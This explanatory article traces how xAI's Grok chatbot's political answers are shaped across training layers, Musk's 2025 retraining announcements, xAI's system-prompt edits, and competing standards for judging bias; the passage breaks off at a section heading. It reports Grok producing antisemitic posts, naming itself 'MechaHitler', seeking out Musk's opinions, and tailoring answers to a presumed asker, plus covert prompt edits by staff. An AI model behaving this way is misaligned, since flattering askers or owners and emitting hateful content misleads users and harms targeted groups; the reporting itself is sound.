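# Retraining a chatbot to correct its perceived political bias: Musk's Grok announcements and how to judge such changes

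## Where a chatbot's political answers come from

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk started in 2023 and that now belongs to SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. People use Grok as an app and on X, Musk's social network, where they can tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true. Like ChatGPT and Claude, it runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he regards as left-leaning. In June 2025, unhappy with Grok's answers, he said that xAI would rewrite Grok's training text and retrain the chatbot.

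On 17 June 2025, a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok's reply, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025), was that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. It gave the Capitol riot of January 2021 and the El Paso shooting of 2019 as examples and cited Reuters and the Government Accountability Office. It added that left-wing violence was rising but more often targeted property. Musk called this false and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it mostly disagreed, citing 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

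A reply like that passes through several layers, and an owner who dislikes it can intervene at any of them.

### From the training text to the reply

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Pretraining first sets these weights by teaching the model to predict the text of an enormous corpus. Ryan Cooper, in a lay account for The American Prospect, explains that the model makes a prediction, an automatic check compares it with the real text, and the relevant weights shift a little if the prediction was wrong. This happens trillions of times. If the corpus holds many news reports and think-tank tallies that attribute more deaths to the right, a sentence to that effect becomes a likely continuation of the user's question, even though the model contains no entry on political violence.

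To change this layer, an owner has to change the text and train the model again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI systems, estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million and took 246 million hours on specialised chips. The estimate covers all of the model's training, and it is very uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

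A pretrained model continues text and is poor at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on example conversations. Then people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Often a separate reward model learns to imitate the raters and scores new answers in their place. Post-training probably produced much of the manner of Grok's reply (the hedging, the named reports, the sentence for the other side). It uses far less text than pretraining. For OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.05 terabytes for the main pretraining stage, 3 gigabytes of example conversations and 810 megabytes of preference data.

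Post-training is therefore the inexpensive way to change a model's weights. David Rozado, a researcher quoted in Mind Matters (2024), fine-tuned a model towards chosen political positions and reported that this took only modest computing and little custom data. His experiment is old by the standards of the field, and a commercial laboratory spends far more on post-training overall, but most of that money goes towards skills such as coding that have little to do with politics.

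The system prompt is a page or so of ordinary language that the operator places before every conversation, and changing it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

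The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises a New York Times analysis that applied this test to the violence question. Reporters used Grok's API, the paid interface for developers, to ask the same 41 political questions under xAI's successive prompts. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". A few sentences of instruction in the prompt of early July were enough to change its answer, and it said that the left had been associated with more incidents.

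Such edits need no training run, and in 2025 people at xAI could make them with little approval. In February an employee inserted an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that the employee had acted alone and that the company had since reversed the change. In May someone else changed the prompt so that Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that this edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on at GitHub, a site that keeps every revision of a file.

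Retrieval adds material that no one at the company wrote. Before answering, Grok may search the web or X, and the model reads the results along with the question. The casualty figures in its second reply about political violence could have come from such a search or from the weights; it is impossible to tell which from the reply alone. Anyone who publishes a page can affect this layer. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, also describes a second fault. When asked for its opinion on a contested subject, Grok 4 looked up what Musk or the company had said. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI corrected that behaviour with a new line in the system prompt, so the layers are not fully separate in practice.

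An owner can also supply the pages that models retrieve. In October 2025 Musk's company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model writes. It opened with about 885,000 articles, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026).

The last stage is the output filter, a separate check that can block a finished reply before the user sees it. There is little evidence that Grok has one. After the chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025, it posted that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That is only a chatbot's description of its own system, and xAI did not answer when Czopek asked what the company was doing. A filter could suppress an answer about political violence, but it would be poorly suited to replacing one conclusion with another.

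The durations and costs below are orders of magnitude for a large commercial chatbot, since companies publish few exact figures.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | Time | Cost | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Terabytes of text, whose effect ends up in the weights | The developer | Months | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | New weights; usually no public record of the text |
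| Post-training | Example conversations and ratings, which adjust the same weights | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights | Days to weeks | Small for a narrow political change | New weights; usually no public record of the examples |
| System prompt | A short text file | The operator, sometimes a single employee | Minutes | Almost nothing | A readable text, if the operator publishes it or users extract it |
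| Retrieval | Search results that the model reads | The operator, and anyone who publishes online | Minutes to days | Low, unless the owner builds the source | Citations and search logs, where users can see them |
| Output filter | A separate program or rule | The operator | Hours to days | Low | Missing or cut-off answers |

### Why many chatbots lean left before anyone intends it

In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six leading chatbots and counted the answers that contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the shares as 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides. Half of the answers from Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing platform Gab, were purely left-leaning, even though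 Gab advertises it as built on conservative principles. People disagree about what should count as neutral on such questions, but since the lean appears even in chatbots whose owners want the opposite, it is unlikely that anyone planned it.

The mix of sources in the training data partly explains a chatbot's political answers. Ceron and colleagues drew large random samples from the training data of three open models and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral. In the main OLMo 3 corpus, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77. Across the four pretraining datasets, the ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55. The post-training data contained less political content but was more imbalanced, with 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the example conversations and 4.46 in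 the preference data. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with the stances of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on only eight points and the confidence intervals are wide (0.46 to 0.98 for the model Falcon 2). The researchers also state that a correlation does not show that altering the data would shift the model's stances.

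A study of Chinese state media offers better evidence on cause. In the study, published in Nature and described in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues added scripted Chinese state news to the training of a small open model. The altered model's answers were more favourable to China than the original's nearly 80% of the time. Adding other Chinese media had a smaller effect, and adding general Chinese text from the web had a smaller one still. So the slant of the training text can change a model's answers, at least in a small model and on the subject of China.

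The raters' preferences push in the same direction. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open reward models on left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and all of them scored the left-leaning statements higher. Because those models imitate subjective human ratings, the researchers also trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, with explicitly political content removed. Eleven of these twelve models still favoured left-leaning statements. Ratings also depend on which raters are included. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their study covered harm rather than party politics, but a developer's choice of whose ratings to keep affects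 what the model learns to say.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, takes the strong view that training for harmlessness and honesty must produce a left lean. He argues that developers train for harm avoidance and fairness, which the left stresses, but not for loyalty, authority or sanctity. He also thinks the lean originates in post-training and doubts that models simply absorb it from the internet. The OLMo 3 data are evidence against this, because the pretrained model already leaned the same way as its later versions, only more weakly. However, pretrained models answer questionnaires erratically, and only one model family in the comparison had data for every stage. The two accounts are compatible if pretraining sets the direction and post-training makes it stronger and easier to see.

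Developers also train chatbots to sound like a well-informed reference work, which defers to official statistics and published research. Grok defended its answer about political violence this way, citing a journal article and a think tank. When one party disputes the expert consensus more often than the other, deference to experts will look partisan regardless of who is right. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar explanation and reports that the political lean is most pronounced when the prompt is in English.

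A chatbot's political answers also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models 500 of the most partisan items from Pew surveys. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77% of items. When the question opened with "As a conservative Republican", that fell to between 14 and 43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat changed the answers far less, probably because the models already answer an anonymous asker as they would someone similar. When the researchers had the models describe that anonymous person, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's report about its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the shift in its answers is stronger evidence. Some of what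 Musk and others read as a chatbot's ideology is the model adapting its answers to a presumed asker.

Grok may also have picked up some of its political lean from competing chatbots. The Decoder suggests that it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their outputs. Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, which means training it to imitate them.

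### Why it matters which layer an owner changes

Prompts have limits as a remedy. The Times analysis found that by 11 July 2025, xAI's edits had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. An owner who wants a larger shift has reason to change the model's weights. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* expected such methods to be more pervasive than crude edits and harder to detect.

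A prompt is text that can leak. Users discovered the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump by asking Grok to show its thought process. Weights contain no such text, so outsiders can judge only the answers, which vary with the wording, the language and the apparent politics of the asker. The cause of a change is also harder to find. The Times could test different prompts on the same model, but a new model may differ from the old one in its corpus, its examples and its raters all at once. The Decoder reports that xAI simply restored an earlier prompt on 15 July, while undoing a change in the weights requires either a saved copy of the old ones or more training.

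The contrast between changing the prompt and changing the weights is not absolute. A company that has kept its old weights can restore them without any new training. The public record of prompts can also be incomplete. When xAI explained the antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed a line of the system prompt that, as Willison noticed, did not appear in the prompt history it had published. How much harder a weight change is to detect, attribute and reverse than a prompt change depends on what the company has saved and what it lets outsiders see.

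## What Musk announced and what xAI is known to have changed

In April 2023, about seven months before Grok appeared, Musk told Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. Grok became his alternative, and Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* quotes him describing the company's aim as "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". Musk has since promised several times to fix Grok's politics. He usually did not say which layer xAI would change, and there is much less public evidence of what the company did than of what he said.

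### Promises and instructions before June 2025

xAI opened Grok to paying subscribers on X in December 2023, and conservatives soon complained about its answers. One of them was the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who found them "woke". As TechCentral recounts, Musk blamed the internet text on which xAI had trained the model, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". He also promised that "Grok will get better", according to Musk Watch, a publication critical of him.

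David Rozado then gave Grok the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores people on economic and social questions. Grok scored as left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk responded that xAI was taking "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". This promise is hard to check because he did not say which layer xAI would change or what score would count as neutral. He attributed the bias to the pretraining corpus, which a company cannot replace immediately, so any quick action must have been in post-training, the prompt or retrieval. xAI did not publicly document any such change.

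A year later, in December 2024, xAI still thought that Grok was biased. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI engineer, wrote that filtering biased ChatGPT responses out of the training data "has been a struggle". Musk Watch quotes him as saying that xAI had confirmed these responses to be the "primary reason" for Grok's remaining bias. He did not publish the test behind that conclusion, but his post is early evidence that xAI was trying to change Grok's politics by removing text from its training data. His explanation also differs from Musk's. If ChatGPT is the main source of the bias, a better filter might be enough, and xAI has less reason to rewrite the rest of the training data. In 2026 Musk admitted that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, so some of the influence that Babuschkin wanted to filter out may have come from xAI's deliberate use of those models.

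The best-documented attempt to shape Grok's politics by changing its weights was xAI's instructions to its "tutors", the workers who annotate and review material for post-training. Business Insider obtained some of these instructions and reported on them in February 2025. According to CBS News, xAI told the tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In reports that xAI also told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

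Other parts of the documents were more even-handed. Grok was not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it was to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. How that last rule works depends on who decides that a side has no merit. Tutors could have used it to defend Grok's June 2025 answer on political violence or to mark it down, according to whether they trusted the published casualty figures.

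Company documents are better evidence than an owner's posts, but these show only what xAI asked its staff to do. The tutors may have applied the instructions unevenly, and political ratings may have been a small part of their work. Musk was calling Grok's answers embarrassing a few months later, so the instructions had not changed them enough to satisfy him.

The unauthorised prompt edits of February and May 2025 are a separate matter, since xAI disowned both. Fortune (2025) reports that Babuschkin blamed the February edit on a former OpenAI employee.

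Some of Grok's answers changed without an announcement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that earlier versions had named Trump, Musk and Putin as the biggest threats to American democracy, and that such statements later softened or disappeared. From April 2025, Grok 2 and Grok 3 also avoided a direct answer when users asked who spread the most disinformation on X, and described misinformation as a matter of views that differ from the "mainstream narrative". The Decoder counts these changes among xAI's interventions but does not establish which layer produced them.

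### The plan of June 2025

Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" about political violence and added, "Working on it." Within days he had another complaint. Phillip Buchanan, a conservative who posts on X as Catturd, accused Grok of lying about him after it linked him to right-wing extremism. Grok replied that he might be objecting to its sources, and it named Rolling Stone and Media Matters, a progressive watchdog that Musk was suing. On Friday 20 June, Musk told the chatbot that its sourcing was "terrible" and added, "You are being updated this week." Al-Sibai's *You Are Being Updated This Week* takes its headline from that reply.

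The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok* reported that the chatbot would "undergo immediate retraining", though Musk had not said that. An update could mean a new prompt, a change to the sources Grok searches, or a round of fine-tuning. xAI could have done any of these within a week, but it could not have pretrained a new model that quickly. Since Musk's complaint was about sources, changing the prompt or the sources Grok searches would have been the most direct response. The next known edit to Grok's published prompt came about two weeks later.

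The next day, 21 June, Musk promised to retrain Grok, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's attempts to politicize his Grok AI are bad for users*. The plan concerned the pretraining corpus. He wrote that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which might be renamed Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling its gaps and removing its mistakes, and would then "retrain on that".

In the same post Musk explained why he thought this was necessary, writing that there was "far too much garbage" in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data. A foundation model is the large pretrained model on which a company builds its products. If the fault lies there, a prompt can only tell the chatbot to work around it. Musk had given Peterson essentially the same explanation in 2023, but now he also proposed a fix.

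A few hours later he asked users of X to reply with "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Axios reported that the replies included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories, and that xAI did not respond to its request for comment. CBS News notes that nobody outside the company knows whether xAI used the submissions or how it checked them. Even many thousands of short replies would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, but a few hundred could matter as fine-tuning examples or as a list of points for the rewriting model to insert.

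Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that she could imagine xAI trying it.

The political answers that Grok 4 gave in July 2025 are poor evidence of how training on the rewritten corpus would affect a model. xAI never released a Grok 3.5, and it released Grok 4 on 9 July, eighteen days after Musk's post. Pretraining a model of that size takes months, so most of that work must have been finished when he announced the plan. He had also described Grok 4 as the model that would do the rewriting, so the first model that could have learned from the rewritten corpus would be a later one.

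### The prompt edits of July 2025

On 4 July Musk posted, "We have improved @Grok significantly," and told users that they should notice a difference. He did not say what xAI had done. The blogger thezvi quotes the post in *No, Grok, No*.

Outsiders could see one change, the new lines about media bias and political incorrectness, because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts in May. According to thezvi, Grok's upgrade came over the holiday weekend. But Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that the prompt was edited on Monday 7 July. If Hansen is right, Musk announced the improvement about three days before the published prompt changed. Musk may have been referring to an edit that xAI had not yet published, or to something else.

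Observers had several theories about what xAI had changed. When Grok cited the Heritage Foundation to condemn the Democrats, thezvi suspected its retrieval system, since whoever controls the sources then controls the answer. Another commentator, quoted in *No, Grok, No*, read Musk's posts as a sign that xAI was fine-tuning the model. After the antisemitic posts of 8 July, thezvi also came to think fine-tuning was the most likely explanation, because he did not believe that one line in a prompt could have caused them. These were informed guesses, as outsiders could read and date only the edits to the prompt.

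| Date in 2025 | What xAI added | What xAI removed |
|---|---|---|
| May | "Truth-seeking and neutrality" as core beliefs; a warning against automatic deference to mainstream authority or media | None known |
| About 7 July | An instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased; permission to make well-substantiated claims that are politically incorrect | Lines urging caution about posts on X and search results |
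| About 8 July | None known | The permission to be politically incorrect |
| 11 July | An instruction to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly | None known |
| 15 July | The permission to be politically incorrect, restored; instructions not to take opinions from Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity | None known |

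The edits follow Musk's complaints closely. In June he objected that Grok relied on the wrong media, and in early July xAI told it to distrust media viewpoints. The documented response to his June complaints was a few sentences in a text file. xAI also added the permission to be politically incorrect, withdrew it within days and put it back a week later. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third of Grok's answers in the New York Times tests had shifted to the left by 11 July, which was not the direction Musk wanted.

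Musk and xAI explained the July failures differently. On 9 July, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, and that xAI was addressing this. Such a tendency usually comes from post-training. On 12 July, xAI instead blamed specific lines in the prompt, including one instructing Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI explicitly excluded the underlying language model as a cause. Both explanations could be true, since an overly compliant model would follow a bad instruction too far. But they call for different repairs, and outsiders can confirm only the change to the prompt.

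Musk was also finding the problem harder than his June posts had suggested. Private Eye quotes him as admitting, after further adjustments, that it was "surprisingly hard to avoid woke libtard cuck and mechahitler". "Mechahitler" was the name Grok had given itself on 8 July. He was in effect conceding that pushing Grok away from answers he considered too left-wing could produce something far worse.

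The edits of 15 July addressed a different fault, which was that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had inferred it should align itself with xAI or Musk. Willison copied the new wording from GitHub. In one edit, xAI instructed Grok to give its own reasoned perspective. In another, made in a separate file, xAI instructed it to trust what it already knew about its identity, and later added "even when asked" to that instruction.

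The separate file matters because Grok has no single prompt. The chatbot that replies to posts on X and the one in the Grok app can run on different instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, reprints a Grok 4 prompt that contains the instruction about identity. The prompt also allows Grok to ignore a user who demands a partisan answer to a subjective political question, and to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. It has no line about politically incorrect claims. Anyone describing a Grok prompt from summer 2025 therefore has to say which product used it and on what date.

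Even a dated file is only partial evidence of what users received. The Decoder points out that xAI can change Grok's responses on its servers without changing the published text. Willison could not tell whether a prompt that appeared in an answer from Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, was that version's own. It might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search.

### From the September interview to Grok 4.7

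Musk returned to the rewriting plan in September 2025 on All-In, a technology podcast hosted by four investors. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him describing the method. He said Grok checks a page, from Wikipedia, a book or a website, for example, for what is true, partly true, false or missing. It then writes a new version that drops the false claims, fixes the partly true ones and fills in what the original left out.

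Musk used the present tense when he said that Grok "uses heavy inference" for this work, meaning that it spends a lot of computing on each page. This is the closest he came to saying that the rewriting had begun. But the remarks that TelecomLive quotes concern the first step of the June plan. In them, he does not say how much text Grok had processed or name any model that xAI had trained on the result. Grokipedia, which followed in October, is public evidence that xAI can produce rewritten reference articles in bulk, but xAI could publish an encyclopedia without changing Grok's weights.

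If xAI carried out the second step, it would have done so in one of the later releases. Public information about how xAI trained its models mostly concerns computing power, reasoning and coding.

| Version | Release | What is known about its training |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | About two months of training before the preview; xAI published the weights in March 2024 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | xAI published the weights of a version called Grok 2.5 in August 2025 |
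| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Ten times the computing power of Grok-2, according to Musk; a larger dataset that reportedly included legal filings |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Pretraining on mathematics, code and "other data"; reward-based training on step-by-step reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Two weeks of blind comparisons between answers on live traffic, which xAI used to refine the model |
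| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Reward-based training on hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them in software engineering |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Data from Cursor, a maker of coding tools that Musk's company had bought |

xAI also released Grok 4.20 in February 2026, Grok 4.3 in April and Grok 4.6 in August, as well as several faster or cheaper variants. There is no known statement from Musk or the company that it trained any of these models on the rewritten corpus.

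xAI has disclosed too little for that silence to count as evidence against it. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's training, tests and limits. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the model's training methods and datasets among the things xAI had not disclosed. "Other data" could cover ordinary web pages, rewritten ones or both. Grok 4.1 did come with a model card and a description of its testing, but these dealt mainly with scores, personality and factual errors. The older models with public weights cannot settle the question either, because xAI built them before Musk announced the plan.

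Grok 4.1 could also have shifted politically without any rewritten text. xAI refined it with feedback from comparisons on live traffic. If the people making those comparisons preferred answers with a particular slant, training on their choices could have strengthened that slant. There is no public breakdown of who they were or how they judged political answers.

Musk still treats training data as a way to shape Grok's character. In August 2026 he told SpaceX employees that the company would train Grok on its internal data, including their work, and called the employees the AI's "parents". Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) presents this as part of a push for human-aligned AI. Adding private text to the training data is a different project from correcting the public text that Musk had called garbage.

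Grok 4.3 came out ten months after Musk promised to retrain Grok on a corrected corpus. In the Washington Post's 2026 test, it still gave purely left-leaning answers almost as often as Claude Opus 4.8. This is some indirect evidence that either xAI had not yet done the retraining or the retraining had left much of the lean in place.

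## Deciding whether there is a bias and what should replace it

Musk's retraining plan began with the charge that one of Grok's answers was "objectively false". Most complaints about a chatbot's politics are hard to test, but this one is easier because the answer included figures and cited sources.

### The figures on political violence

Grok's figures are real but old. They come from a database of terrorist attacks and plots in the United States maintained by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. The Washington Post analysed the database in April 2021, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The rise of domestic terrorism is fueled mostly by far-right extremists* (2021) reprints the result, with exactly the totals that Grok gave. The count runs from 2015 to January 2021. In June 2025 Grok presented it as a count since 2016,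 which was the wrong starting year and ignored the gap of more than four years at the end.

Grok also cited a study in the journal PNAS. *A Comparison of Political Violence by Left-wing, Right-wing and Islamist Extremists* (Jasko, LaFree and colleagues, 2022) found that radical acts by people associated with left-wing causes were less likely to be violent. That supports part of Grok's answer, but knowing how likely an act is to be violent isn't enough to tell which side committed more violent acts.

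Grok's user had asked which side was more violent, but the 2021 CSIS data covers only terrorism. CSIS's *The Military, Police, and the Rise of Terrorism in the United States*, which accompanied the data, defines terrorism as the use or threat of violence by non-state actors to achieve political goals and create a broad psychological impact. The database includes foiled plots as well as attacks, but it leaves out most riots and looting, and hate crimes that do not meet the definition.

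Musk's complaint about "legacy media" has some basis. Katapult, a German magazine, points out that media reports are among the main sources for the CSIS data, so heavier coverage may explain part of the jump in incidents in 2020. Researchers build their own databases and have little to check the CSIS data against, because the United States has no official, comprehensive public database of domestic terrorism (KALW, 2025).

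CSIS has since changed its count. The 2021 version held 980 incidents, while the version used in CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) holds only 750, despite covering more than four additional years. This may be partly because CSIS now specifies that the violence must be premeditated. Axios' *Study* (2025) gives the new totals since 2016 as 152 right-wing and 41 left-wing attacks. The ratio of right-wing to left-wing incidents has fallen only slightly, from 4.0 to 3.7, while the gap in deaths has widened.

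The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts only deaths because it considers murders the hardest form of violence to miscount. It also cites a 2024 count by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency.

| Count | Period | Right-wing incidents | Right-wing deaths | Left-wing incidents | Left-wing deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS data, as the Post analysed them in 2021 | 2015 to January 2021 | 267 | 91 | 66 | 19 |
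| CSIS data of 2025 | 2016 to 4 July 2025 (deaths: past decade) | 152 | 112 | 41 | 13 |
| Cato Institute | 1975 to 2025, without the Oklahoma City bombing | Not counted | 195 | Not counted | 68 |
| National Institute of Justice | Since 1990 | Not given | 520 | Not given | 78 |

The result on deaths is fairly robust. The El Paso shooting killed 23 people, a quarter of the right-wing deaths in Grok's figures, but without it there are still 68 right-wing deaths and 19 left-wing ones. Cato warns that a single attack could reverse the ratio. By Cato's own figures, that would take a left-wing attack on the scale of the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

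Some critics want to add the people who died in the 2020 riots to the left-wing count. Cato looked at the 19 most prominent homicides and found that most of the dead were looters shot by police or property owners, or victims of ordinary crime. Even if all 19 counted as left-wing killings, the newer CSIS figures would show 32 left-wing killings and 112 right-wing ones.

Researchers also disagree about which side a killer belongs to. Cato classed the person charged with killing two Israeli embassy staffers in May 2025 as left-wing, while CSIS called the motive "ethnonationalist", as PolitiFact notes. Cato puts killers from the misogynist "incel" subculture on the right and black supremacists on the left, and readers could object to either choice. But Cato's four coders, working separately, agreed in 95.7% of cases, and Cato says that reversing every disputed classification would not meaningfully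 change the distribution.

Grok's claim that right-wing violence was more frequent is less certain. It holds for terrorist attacks and plots, but none of these counts includes the street fights, riots and vandalism that many people would also call political violence.

In the first half of 2025, CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones. Amy Cooter, an extremism researcher who co-wrote a critique of the study, said in OPB's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025) that five incidents were too few to support an inference. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* warned that the study risked feeding false narratives. Grok could not have known about the study, because CSIS published it three months after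 the exchange. Six incidents out of nearly two hundred do not change the answer for the period since 2016, though they would change it for 2025 alone. CSIS's publication of the finding also counts against the idea that its numbers merely reflect a left-leaning press.

So Grok was right about deaths. It was also right about incidents if the question was about terrorism, but it had no good evidence about violence in general, and it misdated its figures. Musk mentioned none of these faults in his reply and offered no figures of his own. Andrei (2025), in *Elon Musk says he wants to “fix” Grok after the AI disagrees*, quotes Grok's full answer, including its caveat that attribution "remains contentious due to varying definitions of violence".

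### Five standards for a neutral answer

Musk said the answer was false. Other people who call a chatbot biased mean that it treats the two sides unequally, that its answers are far from what most people think, or only that it sounds slanted. Each of these four standards would have required something different of Grok in June 2025.

| Standard | How to test it | What it would have required of Grok |
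|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Compare the answer with the best available evidence | Keep the conclusion on deaths, date the figures correctly and say that they cover only terrorism |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Swap the political sides in a request and compare the two answers | Give the same figures and caveats to a user who asks about left-wing violence and to one who asks about right-wing violence |
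| Centre of public opinion | Compare the answer with surveys | Say what the typical American believes about the question |
| Users' perception of slant | Ask people from both parties to rate the answer | Use wording that both sides find fair, perhaps without a verdict |
| The owner's view | Ask the owner | Drop the claim that the right was more violent |

Equal treatment is the easiest of these to automate, but a chatbot can pass a test for it while giving everyone the same wrong answer. Public opinion is a poor guide to facts. According to the CSIS study, fewer than 4% of Americans express support for partisan violence, but Democrats believe that 45.5% of Republicans support partisan murder, and Republicans believe that 42% of Democrats do. A chatbot tuned to the middle of public belief would overstate that support about tenfold.

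A chatbot can seem less biased to users by saying less. Under its May 2025 prompt, Grok refused to judge the violence question, which probably would have annoyed fewer people than its June answer but also gave them less information.

Accuracy and political balance can also conflict during training. In the 2024 experiment on reward models, nearly all the models trained to score true statements higher also scored left-leaning statements higher. Perhaps more of the left-leaning statements agreed with the evidence, in which case equalising the scores would reduce accuracy somewhat. Or perhaps the models learned to reward wording that true and left-leaning statements happen to share, in which case equalising the scores would only remove an accidental association. A developer has to know which explanation is right before correcting the scores.

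Later work found the same tension in a deployed product. According to Hvylya, which summarises an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, a recent study found that Grok's fact-checks on X roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers when it could search the web. Grok also labelled posts from Republicans as misinformation more often than posts from Democrats. People who trust professional fact-checkers will conclude that Grok is accurate and that Republicans spread false claims more often, while people who distrust them, as Musk does, will conclude that Grok and the fact-checkers are both biased.

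A model's measured lean also depends on the test. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites one study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, the questionnaire that Rozado gave Grok in 2023. He cites another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda. An owner who adjusts a model until its questionnaire score is centrist may therefore push its answers on concrete policies right of centre.

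The usual solution is to demand accuracy on questions of fact and balance on questions of value. This is sensible, but someone still has to sort the questions, and Timoneda counts that sorting among the political choices developers make. The dispute over violence involves both kinds of question. How many people right-wing attackers killed is a question of fact, at least once someone has classified the attackers. Whether a burned police station should weigh as much as a shooting is a question of value, and using a single word such as "violent" hides the difference between the two questions.

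### How companies and newspapers have tested for bias

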